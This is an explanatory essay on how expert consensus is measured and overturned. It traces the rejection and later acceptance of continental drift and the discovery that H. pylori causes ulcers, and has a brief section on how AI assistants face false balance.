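# When settled consensus was overturned, and when contested views became settled: the historical record and what it implies for AI systems

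## What is a settled consensus, and what counts as a reversal?

An expert consensus is agreement among nearly all the relevant experts that a claim is true or that a practice is right. Doctors agree that HIV causes AIDS, and geologists agree that continents move. Most people have to rely on such agreement because they lack the time and training to check the evidence themselves. But experts have also abandoned views they once agreed on. Geologists once held that continents don't move. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, health authorities told whole populations to eat less fat, many biologists backed eugenics, and psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. These five cases often appear together in lists of expert blunders, but they differ in what the experts agreed on and in how many of them actually agreed.

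A question is settled when the relevant experts have a consensus and no longer treat the matter as open. It is contested when informed people still disagree after looking at the same evidence. Philosophers disagree about how much agreement a consensus requires. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a handbook survey of the debate, reports that Tucker expects complete agreement within a community of experts. Miller finds this too strict, because somebody in a large enough field will always dissent. A few scientists, for example, still deny that HIV causes AIDS. Miller would call a view the consensus once it is well established in a field's institutions and dissent survives only at the margins. The philosopher of science Peter Vickers, in *What is future-proof science?* (2022), instead requires that at least 95% of a large, international and diverse community be willing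 to call the claim a scientific fact.

### How to measure agreement

The obvious way to measure scientific consensus is to survey scientists. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to ask whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed. Although the claim is about as secure as any in medicine, that figure is below the threshold Vickers had set two years earlier.

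Part of the shortfall seems to come from the wording. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78% agreed. Vickers and colleagues suspected that agreement was lowered by the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", which is awkward in Spanish, and by the invitation, in which the sender introduced herself as a philosopher. When they wrote to CONICET's scientists again with the statement that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of the 143 who answered agreed and one was neutral. Other respondents may object on principle to calling anything beyond doubt, or may enjoy being contrary. The team concluded that a raw percentage means little and should be compared with the result the same method gives for a claim nobody seriously doubts. On that reading, a solid consensus scores roughly 93% in their survey, and the 95% threshold does not carry over from one questionnaire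 to another. Their network, now called C-SCOPE, has provisional agreement from more than 80 institutions for its 2024–27 phase, which should make such comparisons easier.

The result also depends on who counts as an expert. Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, found that between 91% and 100% of Earth scientists accepted human-caused warming, with agreement generally rising with expertise. Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?* offers two possible explanations for a similar result in an earlier survey. People may converge on the truth as they learn more, or journals may shut out dissenters, who then never count as experts. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Surveys of this kind also rarely show how confident experts are, because, as the same essay points out, someone who is 51% sure of a claim can tick the same box as someone who is certain.

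Counting published papers avoids the problem of unanswered emails. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, reviewed 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming, which is the source of the often-quoted 97% figure. But 66.4% of the abstracts took no position. When Cook and colleagues invited scientists to rate their own papers, only 35.5% of the rated papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. So many of the papers whose abstracts took no position probably did take one in the full text. Silence is hard to interpret in any case. Chemists who write about water don't stop to endorse the existence of atoms, so a count like this one could find few endorsements of a claim because it is so settled.

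Another way to identify consensus is through citations. Miller describes an algorithm by Shwed and Bearman that looks for clusters of papers in a field's citation network, assuming that a citation more likely signals agreement than disagreement. Bruggeman and colleagues objected that different clusters emerge when approving citations are separated from critical ones. Sorting them requires the human judgement that the algorithm was supposed to remove. Language models might do some of this sorting. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) tests the idea on 5,446 papers about high-temperature superconductivity and reweights the results by date. Some such correction is necessary because old papers stay in the literature after the people who wrote them have changed their minds.

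Most people learn of a consensus from an official statement. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) notes that a committee or gatekeeper usually declares the consensus, and that nobody tries to measure opinion in the whole profession. Committees can also hide their disagreements to protect their members' reputations or the public's trust, and they may consult the wrong experts. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced as a "FACT" that COVID-19 was not airborne. Within days, as Charles C. Mann recounts in Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* (2025), a group of aerosol researchers and ventilation engineers contacted the organisation to object. The organisation did not call the virus "airborne" until December 2021. The people who knew most about how particles travel through air had never been part of the consensus that appeared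 to collapse.

An official body can also abandon a consensus that experts still hold. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had cited decades of research showing that vaccines do not cause autism. According to Scientific American, the new version stated that this claim was not evidence-based. AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), published within days, said that researchers around the world had studied the question for more than 25 years and had all found no link.

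All of these methods measure opinion, not the weight of the evidence. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, points out that researchers can agree because they share a bias or a common enemy. They can also copy one another. Skeptic gives the example of dentists who recommend sugar-free gum. Most of them may never have read a study of it, and may recommend it because they have heard that other dentists do. If so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

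### What a consensus can be about

Experts can agree on at least four sorts of claim:

- A fact about the world: light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.
- The effect of a practice: mammograms for women in their forties prevent deaths from breast cancer.
- A classification that mixes fact and value: grief that lasts for more than a year is a mental disorder.
- A moral or policy judgement: the government should ban the sale of bacon.

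Evidence alone can overturn a claim about the world. If the aether existed, sufficiently delicate instruments should have detected its effects. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley built such instruments and found nothing. Not all physicists gave up the aether immediately (Hendrik Lorentz declared himself "utterly at a loss"). They needed a better theory, but they did not have to change their values. Evidence alone can also overturn claims about the effects of a practice. Researchers can test a treatment by giving it to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing deaths in the two groups.

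Measurements alone can't settle a classification. Psychiatrists can find out how long grief usually lasts and how badly it disrupts people's work and sleep. Two of them could accept all of those findings and still disagree about whether the grieving person is ill, because "disorder" implies that something has gone wrong and that medicine ought to step in. Even classifications with much less at stake involve a choice. When the International Astronomical Union decided in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet, it did so by redefining the word "planet". Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, cites that decision as the epitome of the damage scientists have done to their own standing.

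Evidence alone cannot settle moral and policy judgements, for a logical reason that philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Even if we knew exactly how much bacon raises the risk of a heart attack, nothing would follow about banning it without a further premise, such as that the state should protect adults from risks they choose to run. No trial can supply that premise. This holds even if there are moral truths, as many philosophers think, because counting heart attacks would not reveal them. Evidence still matters to such judgements, often a great deal. If the argument for a ban rested on heart attacks and bacon turned out to be harmless, that argument would fail. But supporters could still defend the ban for another reason, such as the welfare of pigs, without contradicting any data.

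Real disputes tend to mix the types. In mammography, for example, the advice changed direction while the data, on Mann's account, changed little. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an influential expert panel, recommended against routine screening for women in their forties because almost 2,000 of them would need screening to save one life. In 2024 it recommended in favour. Eight large randomised trials (experiments that assign people to screening or no screening by chance) show a large benefit for a few women and smaller harms, such as false alarms and needless surgery, for many more. People who accept all eight trials can still disagree about how many false alarms one life is worth, because that is a value judgement.

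### Reversals, revisions and majorities

A reversal is the abandonment of a consensus for a view that contradicts it. A revision narrows or corrects the earlier view but keeps its core. The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. Until 1956 physicists assumed that every physical process has a mirror image that obeys the same laws. Then a team led by Chien-Shiung Wu tested the weak nuclear force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay, and found that it breaks this rule. Mann counts this as a reversal, perhaps the last sweeping one in particle physics. Yet the rule still holds for electromagnetism and for the force that binds atomic nuclei. Wu's team reversed the consensus if it was that all forces respect mirror symmetry, but revised it if its core was the symmetry of the forces physicists had actually tested. The number of reversals someone counts therefore depends partly on how they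 define each consensus.

Some supposed reversals had no consensus to begin with. In the 1950s and 1960s an approach called S-matrix theory dominated particle physics, and later gave way to the theory of quarks. But sceptics had worked on the alternative throughout. S-matrix theory was a majority view that lost its lead, which is a much more ordinary event than the fall of a consensus.

There was even less of a consensus behind the supposed ice-age scare of the 1970s. Critics of climate science often claim that climatologists once agreed the Earth was about to freeze, and they can cite a 1975 Newsweek story, "The cooling world". Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, checked the research literature from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 20 that were neutral and 44 that pointed to warming. The cooling papers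 drew only 12% of the citations. The same literature illustrates revision. Later work showed that just two of the papers, one on each side, had the direction of the effect wrong. Researchers refined the findings of the others, some heavily, without reversing them.

### Why the famous cases mislead

People rarely write books about a consensus that held, such as chemists' continued belief in atoms. An overturned consensus makes a better story, with a lone hero and a stubborn establishment. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases people examine are not typical of the whole class. It also distorts the picture of dissenters. Miller remarks that for every Galileo, there are hundreds of misguided contrarians whom history has forgotten. If a thousand people challenge a consensus, ten turn out to be right, and historians write about only those ten, every challenger readers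 learn about will have been right.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been foreseeable, then makes the losing side look foolish. For example, the French physician Alphonse Laveran saw living parasites in the blood of malaria patients and concluded that they caused the disease. His fiercest critics, followers of Louis Pasteur, insisted that the cause had to be a bacterium. That was a sensible guess, because bacteria had just been found to cause anthrax, cholera and tuberculosis. Since the guess turned out to be wrong, their insistence now looks like dogmatism, and some of it probably was.

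The five episodes are themselves famous cases, so they can show how a consensus fails but not how often.

### Why this matters for AI assistants

A doctor with an outdated belief misinforms her own patients, but an AI assistant answers the same question for a very large number of people. The companies that train these systems have to decide which claims the assistant should state plainly and which it should present as open. An assistant that treats every consensus as final would have helped entrench the ones that failed, but one that treats them all as provisional will present settled questions as if the two sides had comparable support, an error known as false balance.

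False balance is an easy mistake because dissent looks larger than it is when people count dissenters instead of considering what share of scientists they represent. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that opposes the theory of evolution, has collected signatures from more than 1,000 dissenting "scientists", including surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues calculate that the world has at least 10 million scientists if the word is defined that broadly, so 1,000 signatures are compatible with 99.99% agreement.

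The type of claim also matters. When nearly all experts accept a fact, that is usually a good reason for an assistant to state it plainly. But their shared view about what the law should be is a preference, and an assistant that reported it as a finding would give it scientific authority it doesn't have.

The table sorts the five episodes by type of claim. The dates are approximate, and it is debatable whether there was ever a strict consensus on dietary fat or eugenics.

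| Claim | Who held it | Dates | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The continents stay in fixed positions | Most geologists, above all in the United States | 1920s to 1960s | Fact about the world |
| Stress and stomach acid, rather than an infection, cause ulcers | Most specialists in digestive diseases | 1950s to early 1990s | Fact about the world |
| Eating less fat prevents heart disease | US health authorities and many nutrition researchers | Late 1970s to 2015 | Effect of a practice |
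| The state should discourage or prevent "unfit" people from having children | Many biologists, doctors and politicians in North America and Europe | 1900s to 1940s | Moral or policy judgement, resting on claims about heredity |
| Homosexuality is a mental disorder | The American Psychiatric Association | 1952 to 1973 | Classification that mixes fact and value |

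## Why did American geologists reject continental drift, and what changed their minds?

Continental drift is the slow movement of the continents across the Earth's surface. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed it in a lecture in Frankfurt in January 1912, when he was 31 and had been reading geology seriously for about four months. Most American geologists dismissed the idea for the next half century, then changed their minds within about a decade. Continental drift is now part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell is made of rigid plates that move relative to one another.

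### Wegener's case

Others had noticed before Wegener that South America looks as if it would fit against Africa. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius suggested in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away, and Pellegrini's *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2019) lists more than a dozen later writers with similar ideas. Wegener's contribution was to gather evidence from specialists who rarely read one another's work. He set it out in *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* (1915), which he revised three times, the last in 1929.

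Like the coastlines, the rocks match. According to *On the origin of continents* (Works in Progress, 2026), a belt of folded mountains in South Africa lines up, imperfectly, with a range in Argentina. Fossils of the same species turn up on continents separated by an ocean. Traces of ancient climates show that glaciers once scraped across parts of South America, Africa, India and Australia. If those continents were where they are today, the ice must have covered much of the Southern Hemisphere, which would have taken more water than the oceans hold. If they were grouped around the South Pole, the ice sheets need not have been larger than those of the recent ice ages.

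Geologists already had other explanations for the fossils. The Austrian Eduard Suess thought the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, like a drying apple. Its crust wrinkled into mountains, and large pieces of land collapsed to become ocean floor, so animals could once have walked where there is now sea. Others proposed long land bridges that had since vanished, such as Archhelenis, which ran from Africa to Brazil. In the United States, most geologists followed James Dwight Dana, who held that the continents and oceans had been in place since the planet solidified.

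By 1912 the theory that the Earth was shrinking faced serious objections. The historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that the folds in the Alps and Appalachians would have required an impossible amount of shrinkage, and that physicists had discovered a source of heat inside the Earth, radioactivity. Gravity measurements also showed that continents float on denser material below, a condition called isostasy, so neither a continent nor a land bridge made of the same rock could sink to the ocean floor. Wegener argued that since fossils showed the continents had once been connected, and the connection could not have sunk, the continents must have moved apart.

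### What was wrong with it

Wegener had a much weaker account of how the continents moved. He pictured them pushing through the ocean floor like icebreakers through a frozen sea, driven by tidal forces and the Earth's spin, but those forces are far too small. He also relied on laboratory results suggesting that continental rock melts at a temperature 200 to 300 degrees higher than the rock beneath the oceans, which would have left the ocean floor soft enough to give way. By the end of the 1920s it was clear that most continental rock melts at a lower temperature than ocean-floor rock, so the continents would have been softer than the floor they were supposed to push through.

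Wegener also overestimated the speed of drift, citing astronomical measurements that put Greenland's movement away from Europe at 10 metres a year. *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* (Vine, 1966) later put the separation of Greenland and Britain at about 2 centimetres a year, so Wegener's figure was about 500 times too high. He found such speeds believable because he thought Greenland and Europe had separated during the recent ice ages, but they had actually separated about 60 million years ago.

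So a geologist in 1925 had decent reasons to reject the theory as Wegener presented it. It is harder to explain why so many American geologists spent decades rejecting the idea that continents move at all.

### Why the Americans in particular?

Geologists in the 1920s had several mechanisms for drift to argue about, so Oreskes thinks the usual explanation for its rejection, that it lacked a mechanism, is false. Frederick Vine, the British geophysicist whose work did much to establish drift, called the lack of a mechanism one of the "main stumbling blocks" in his 1966 paper. But John Joly in Ireland had already proposed that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer under the continents and set them loose. Reginald Daly at Harvard proposed that the continents slid downhill under gravity. In Britain, Arthur Holmes suggested that heat drives convection currents in the mantle, the thick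 layer beneath the crust, and that these currents drag the continents along. Holmes's mechanism required the mantle only to yield slowly under steady pressure, not to be liquid. Scandinavia, which is still rising now that the weight of its ice sheet is gone, showed that the mantle does yield this way.

Both views are partly right. Nobody in the 1930s could show that Holmes's currents existed, so drift did lack a demonstrated mechanism. But geologists in Britain and South Africa lacked one too, and many of them were far more receptive, so the missing mechanism can't explain why Americans were unusually hostile.

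Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, argues that the theory clashed with how American geologists thought geology should be done. They prized what the Chicago geologist T.C. Chamberlin called the method of multiple working hypotheses, which meant collecting observations and considering several explanations without becoming attached to one. Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and then looked for support. Americans also relied on uniformitarianism, the principle of interpreting the past by what we see in the present. They routinely inferred ancient climates from the kinds of fossil animals they found, and drift threatened to make such inferences unreliable.

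The remaining conflict was over isostasy. Two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, had predicted gravity readings across the United States very precisely by assuming that the crust varies in density but extends down to the same depth everywhere. Drift contradicted this assumption, because colliding continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than in others. This seems the most respectable of the Americans' reasons for rejecting drift, since scientists should be reluctant to give up a model that makes accurate predictions.

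The appeal to method is less convincing given what Americans accepted instead. In the early 1930s Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had at times risen to join the continents and then subsided. Geologists who had accused Wegener of fitting the facts to a theory accepted this proposal with little objection, even though, as Oreskes points out, the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain.

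Where geologists worked probably also mattered. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from an American science education group, notes that few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the best evidence was. The historian Henry Frankel likewise attributes the split over drift to local geology. Works in Progress calls this explanation appealing but objects that Frankel never says which local puzzles drift did or didn't solve. Still, American geologists who travelled to Antarctica often came to accept drift. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America in 1923, with American funding, to compare its rocks with those at home, and found strong support for Wegener. His 1937 book on drift had little effect in North America.

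Historians also disagree about when American geologists made up their minds. The conventional date is 1926, when the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York, and Works in Progress still treats that meeting as decisive. In *American Intransigence* (2007), the historian Robert Newman argues that it decided very little. He says Americans had already discussed drift at length, and that the symposium mattered much less than a 1928 volume that purported to contain its papers. He doesn't think those papers justified rejecting every form of drift. In his account, a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion brought about the final rejection, which Schuchert and Willis completed with a pair of coordinated articles in 1932 (Oreskes dates their proposal to 1933). If Newman is right, the American consensus owed a good deal to the authority of a few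 senior men, so it was weaker evidence against drift than the number of geologists who agreed would suggest.

There was no such agreement outside the United States. A 1922 review in *Nature* said that the theory, if substantiated, might transform thought as Copernicus had. Prominent geologists in Switzerland, the Netherlands, South Africa, Australia and Britain supported it, as did Daly in the United States. Supporters were a minority in Europe, and many Europeans were scathing, but they kept working on the problem. There was therefore probably never a worldwide consensus against drift, though American geologists came much closer to one than anyone else.

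### The evidence that ended the dispute

The first new evidence came from the magnetism of old rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and lock in place, so the rock preserves the direction of the magnetic pole at that time. In the 1950s, British groups led by P.M.S. Blackett and S.K. Runcorn found that the magnetism in old rocks pointed to places far from today's pole, so either the pole or the continents had moved.

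Comparing rocks from different continents can show whether the pole or the continents moved. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age should point to the same spot on every continent. But rocks from Europe and North America point to spots that differ by a consistent amount, and the difference disappears if one closes up the Atlantic. This converted Runcorn to continental drift, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, but most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to judge the result. The specialists were also divided, which gave other geologists a reason to wait.

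Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess revived Holmes's convection currents in a new form, in what he called "an essay in geopoetry". Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, a chain of underwater mountains that runs through the world's oceans. The floor then spreads outwards and eventually sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. This dealt with the most serious objection to Wegener, that continents would have to plough through the ocean floor, because in Hess's account the floor moves with them.

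Sea-floor spreading could also be tested magnetically. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and during reversed periods a compass needle would have pointed south. Vine and Matthews (1963), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, reasoned that new sea floor would take on the direction of the field as it cooled and keep that direction as it moved away from the ridge. After several reversals, the floor on each side should have parallel stripes of alternating magnetism. The US Navy had funded much of the surveying of the sea floor, and geophysicists had already found unexplained stripes off the west coast of North America. Vine and Matthews modelled magnetic readings from a ridge in the Indian Ocean. A uniformly magnetised sea floor produced curves little like the measured ones, but blocks of alternating magnetism about 20 kilometres wide reproduced their general form.

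The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected it as too speculative, according to the Geological Survey of Canada's *87. Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. The objection had some basis. Vine later admitted that there was very little concrete evidence for the idea at the time, and one expert on the Pacific stripes denied that any ran parallel to the crests of ridges.

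The width of a stripe gives the speed of the sea floor. Backus (1964), in *Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges*, took a stripe 20 kilometres wide and supposed that the field had stayed the same way round for half a million years while it formed:

20 km ÷ 500,000 years = 2,000,000 cm ÷ 500,000 years = 4 cm per year

That is the speed on one side of the ridge. The other side moves the opposite way, so the ocean widens by 8 centimetres a year.

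This alone proves nothing, because any width divided by any time gives some speed. A stronger test is whether a single speed can account for a whole series of stripes, using reversal dates obtained independently of the stripes. By the mid-1960s, Allan Cox, Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple had dated the reversals of the last few million years, using the magnetism of rocks and the radioactive decay of the potassium in them.

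Pitman and Heirtzler (1966), in *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, applied the test to readings from the research ship *Eltanin*. A spreading speed of 4.5 centimetres a year on each side of the ridge fitted the known reversals of the last 3.4 million years. The readings were also so symmetrical that when Pitman and Heirtzler reversed one profile and laid it beside the original, even small wiggles matched out to about 500 kilometres from the ridge. They then compressed the Pacific pattern to suit a speed of 1 centimetre a year and found that it also fitted readings from a ridge near Iceland well.

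A correction to the timetable of magnetic reversals gave further support to sea-floor spreading. The timetable that Vine and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson used in 1965 implied that the sea floor near Vancouver Island had spread at a very erratic speed. Doell and Dalrymple then identified a brief reversal about 900,000 years ago that the timetable had missed, and including it made the speed much steadier. Vine remarked that he and Wilson could have predicted the reversal if they'd had more faith in their own idea.

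Earthquakes provided an independent test of seafloor spreading. Cracks called fracture zones cut across the ocean ridges, and the ridge on one side of a crack often sits well to the left or right of the ridge on the other. Wilson pointed out in 1965 that if each piece of ridge stays put and pushes new floor outwards, the floor between the two pieces must slide in the opposite direction to the one expected if a single ridge had broken and its halves were still sliding apart. Sykes (1967), in *Mechanism of Earthquakes and Nature of Faulting on the Mid-Oceanic Ridges*, worked out the direction of movement in 17 earthquakes. Ten were on fracture zones, and the movement in all ten matched Wilson's prediction. Sykes used a new worldwide network of seismographs, and less than 1% of the readings contradicted the proposed solution. In older studies of this kind, the figure was often 15 to 20%.

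In 1967 and 1968 Jason Morgan, and separately Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, showed that all this motion could be described as rigid plates turning on a sphere.

### How fast did opinion change?

Pitman and Heirtzler presented their profile to the American Geophysical Union in April 1966 and met scepticism in the corridors. Morford (2016) writes in *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics*, a history published by the observatory where they worked, that the scientific community had moved past its doubts by spring 1967. That seems too early, because an April 1967 magazine report, reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, described geologists as split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet think it amounted to proof. Helmut Weissert, a student in Zurich in the late 1960s, told the European Geosciences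 Union that the university in Bern didn't teach plate tectonics at the time. His own professor of Alpine geology found the theory interesting but said it did not work for the Alps.

Drilling helped settle the matter. From 1968 the ship *Glomar Challenger* brought up sediment from the ocean floor, including from five places where Pitman and Heirtzler had estimated the floor's age from its magnetism. Fossils in the sediment confirmed their estimates. By the early 1970s, according to Oreskes, plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

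Pellegrini reports that a survey of American geologists, published by Nitecki and colleagues in 1978, found that 22% accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% did by 1977. The earlier figure probably relies on people's memories, and some may have remembered accepting drift sooner than they did. But even if the true figure were 11%, opposition to drift would have fallen short of the 95% agreement that Vickers requires for a consensus. Vickers uses drift as a test case for this standard.

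Pellegrini draws a different lesson from the survey. Recent converts and firm opponents knew equally little about the new literature, while those who knew it well had mostly accepted drift before 1970. He concludes that evidence mainly reinforces the views of people who are already convinced, and that broader habits of thought matter more, such as the taste for change that Darwin had brought to biology. But the same results also fit a simpler explanation, that the people who read the evidence were persuaded by it and the others later followed them. Darwin's influence also doesn't explain the timing, since biologists had accepted evolution long before most geologists accepted drift.

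Some scientists never accepted continental drift. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained in 1969 of "biased propaganda" for it, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections to the theory.

### What did Wegener get right?

Wegener was right that the continents move and that they were once joined. Oreskes judges that plate tectonics has largely confirmed the evidence Wegener and du Toit collected. In the 1980s astronomers began to measure the movement directly by timing radio signals from distant quasars at telescopes on different continents. Works in Progress gives the result as 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year, about as fast as fingernails grow.

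Wegener was wrong about how continents move. They are embedded in plates that include the ocean floor, and tides and the Earth's spin do not push them through it. Holmes came much closer with his convection currents, although he thought they dragged the continents rather than whole plates. The critics of the 1920s were right about Wegener's forces and about the speed of Greenland, but wrong to think this disproved drift itself. In 1912, Wegener had written that geologists would have to establish whether the continents had moved before they could hope to find out why.

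## Did doctors ignore the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers?

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The main cause is infection with a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and antibiotics usually cure it. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid and stress. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee gastroenterologist Barry Marshall, reported the bacterium in 1983, and an American consensus conference recommended antibiotics in 1994. That eleven-year delay was short compared with the half century American geologists took to accept continental drift, but popular accounts often treat it as a scandal. Weintraub (2010) wrote in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth* that the medical elite were wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise".

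### Why doctors blamed acid

The acid theory had good evidence behind it. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes how the surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers. In 1943 he and a colleague introduced an operation that cuts the vagus nerve, which controls the release of acid. The operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s, when drugs began to replace it. In *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978), a trial with 85 patients, ulcers healed in 84% of those who took the acid-lowering drug cimetidine for six weeks and in 38% of those who took a placebo. Patients whose ulcers failed to heal produced more acid than the others.

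Ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drug and healed again when they restarted it. In hindsight, this suggests another cause that the drug didn't treat, but it would also happen if some people simply made more acid than their stomach lining could withstand.

Stress seemed to explain why some people were vulnerable. Ulcers became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that British doctors spoke of the "war ulcer". By 1950 many researchers thought several causes worked together. Two of them, Sullivan and McKell, attributed ulcers to the ratio of harmful factors to the body's resistance. The harmful factors they listed included personality, emotional strain and heredity, but not bacteria.

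### Why they stopped looking for bacteria

Researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875. In the early twentieth century, Fenton Turck and Edward Rosenow each suspected a different species of causing ulcers. Rosenow thought the infection spread from the teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the source. Other researchers could not reproduce either man's results. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in up to 37% of the stomach specimens they examined, but their study was small and almost nobody followed it up.

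In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no spiral bacteria. He had used haematoxylin and eosin, a common stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Silver shows them well, as Freedberg and Barron had pointed out in a paper that Palmer cited.

In the usual account, this study settled the question for about 20 years. It was large, its author was an authority, and it agreed with what medical students already learned, that acid kills any bacteria that reach the stomach. A doctor who believed this had no reason to look for bacteria and could explain any that turned up as contamination. In 1975, for example, Steer and Colin-Jones saw bacteria in 80% of their patients with stomach ulcers. They identified the bacteria as *Pseudomonas*, which could have been contamination, and the finding was soon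 forgotten.

Radomski and colleagues doubt that Palmer's study had this effect. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before it appeared. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". Their sample was mostly American and may have missed relevant work in other languages. Still, if researchers had been busy with the bacterial theory before Palmer, more of these papers would probably have mentioned it. His study probably confirmed a decision most researchers had already made to set the theory aside.

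### What Warren and Marshall found

In June 1979 Warren noticed what looked like bacteria on a badly inflamed piece of stomach lining. In *The discovery and pathology of H pylori* (Warren 1999), he recalls that his colleagues didn't agree that they were there until he used a silver stain. He had an advantage over Palmer's generation, because flexible endoscopes had recently made it easy to take fresh tissue from living patients. Older specimens often came from surgery or corpses, and had deteriorated.

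Marshall joined him in 1981, and the next year they studied 100 patients who had come to the Royal Perth Hospital for an endoscopy. They also tried to grow the bacterium, but the first 34 attempts failed, probably because the laboratory threw the dishes away after two days. Over Easter 1982 a dish stayed in the incubator longer, and colonies appeared.

*Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984) reported the bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients. Of 57 tissue samples with bacteria, 55 showed gastritis, which is inflammation of the stomach lining. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005) reports that all the patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 80% of those with stomach ulcers.

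The link between bacteria and gastritis remained when Marshall and Warren left out the 31 patients with ulcers, which suggests that the bacteria had not just moved into tissue an ulcer had already damaged. They could not rule out that gastritis came first and made the stomach easier to infect, and they wrote that a study of this kind can't prove cause and effect. They thought the bacterium was "probably" a cause of ulcers too.

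Marshall infected himself to try to settle whether the bacteria or the inflammation came first. He had failed to produce the disease in animals, so in July 1984, after a biopsy of his stomach, he drank about a billion of the bacteria. He felt well for five days, then had bad breath, nausea and vomiting. A biopsy on the tenth day found severe gastritis and large numbers of bacteria, and his symptoms cleared up after two weeks.

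The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium can cause gastritis, rather than only settling in stomachs that already have it, but it was not evidence that the bacterium causes ulcers. Marshall never developed an ulcer, contrary to the full headline of Weintraub's profile. Most infected people never develop one either, which made the theory hard to believe. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, a history of the discovery's reception, quotes Marshall as saying that he could easily have convinced sceptics if the bacterium had occurred only in ulcer patients.

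### The trials that changed the consensus

If the bacterium causes ulcers, killing it should stop them from coming back. Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988), in *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (an earlier name for the bacterium), tested this in 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers. They randomly assigned the patients to cimetidine or a bismuth compound, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. According to Warren, the trial showed that ulcers recur with the bacteria but rarely without them.

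A sceptic could still object that bismuth might protect the stomach lining directly, in which case the death of the bacteria would be a side effect. Some researchers who favoured the bacterial theory were cautious too. Tanenbaum quotes Rauws and Tytgat, who published a similar study in 1990, as saying it did not prove the bacterium was the cause.

*Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole* (1993) dealt with the objection by leaving bismuth out. All 104 patients had the infection and a history of recurring duodenal ulcers, and all took ranitidine, which lowers stomach acid. Half also took two antibiotics for 12 days, and the other half took identical-looking placebos.

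| Result | Antibiotics and ranitidine | Placebo and ranitidine |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium eradicated | 46 of 52 (89%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Ulcer healed after six weeks | 48 of 52 (92%) | 39 of 52 (75%) |
| Ulcer returned within 12 months of healing | 4 of 50 (8%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |

Without antibiotics, the acid-lowering drug healed three-quarters of the ulcers, so a doctor who looked only at the first six weeks would have had little reason to doubt the acid theory. The large difference appeared over the following year.

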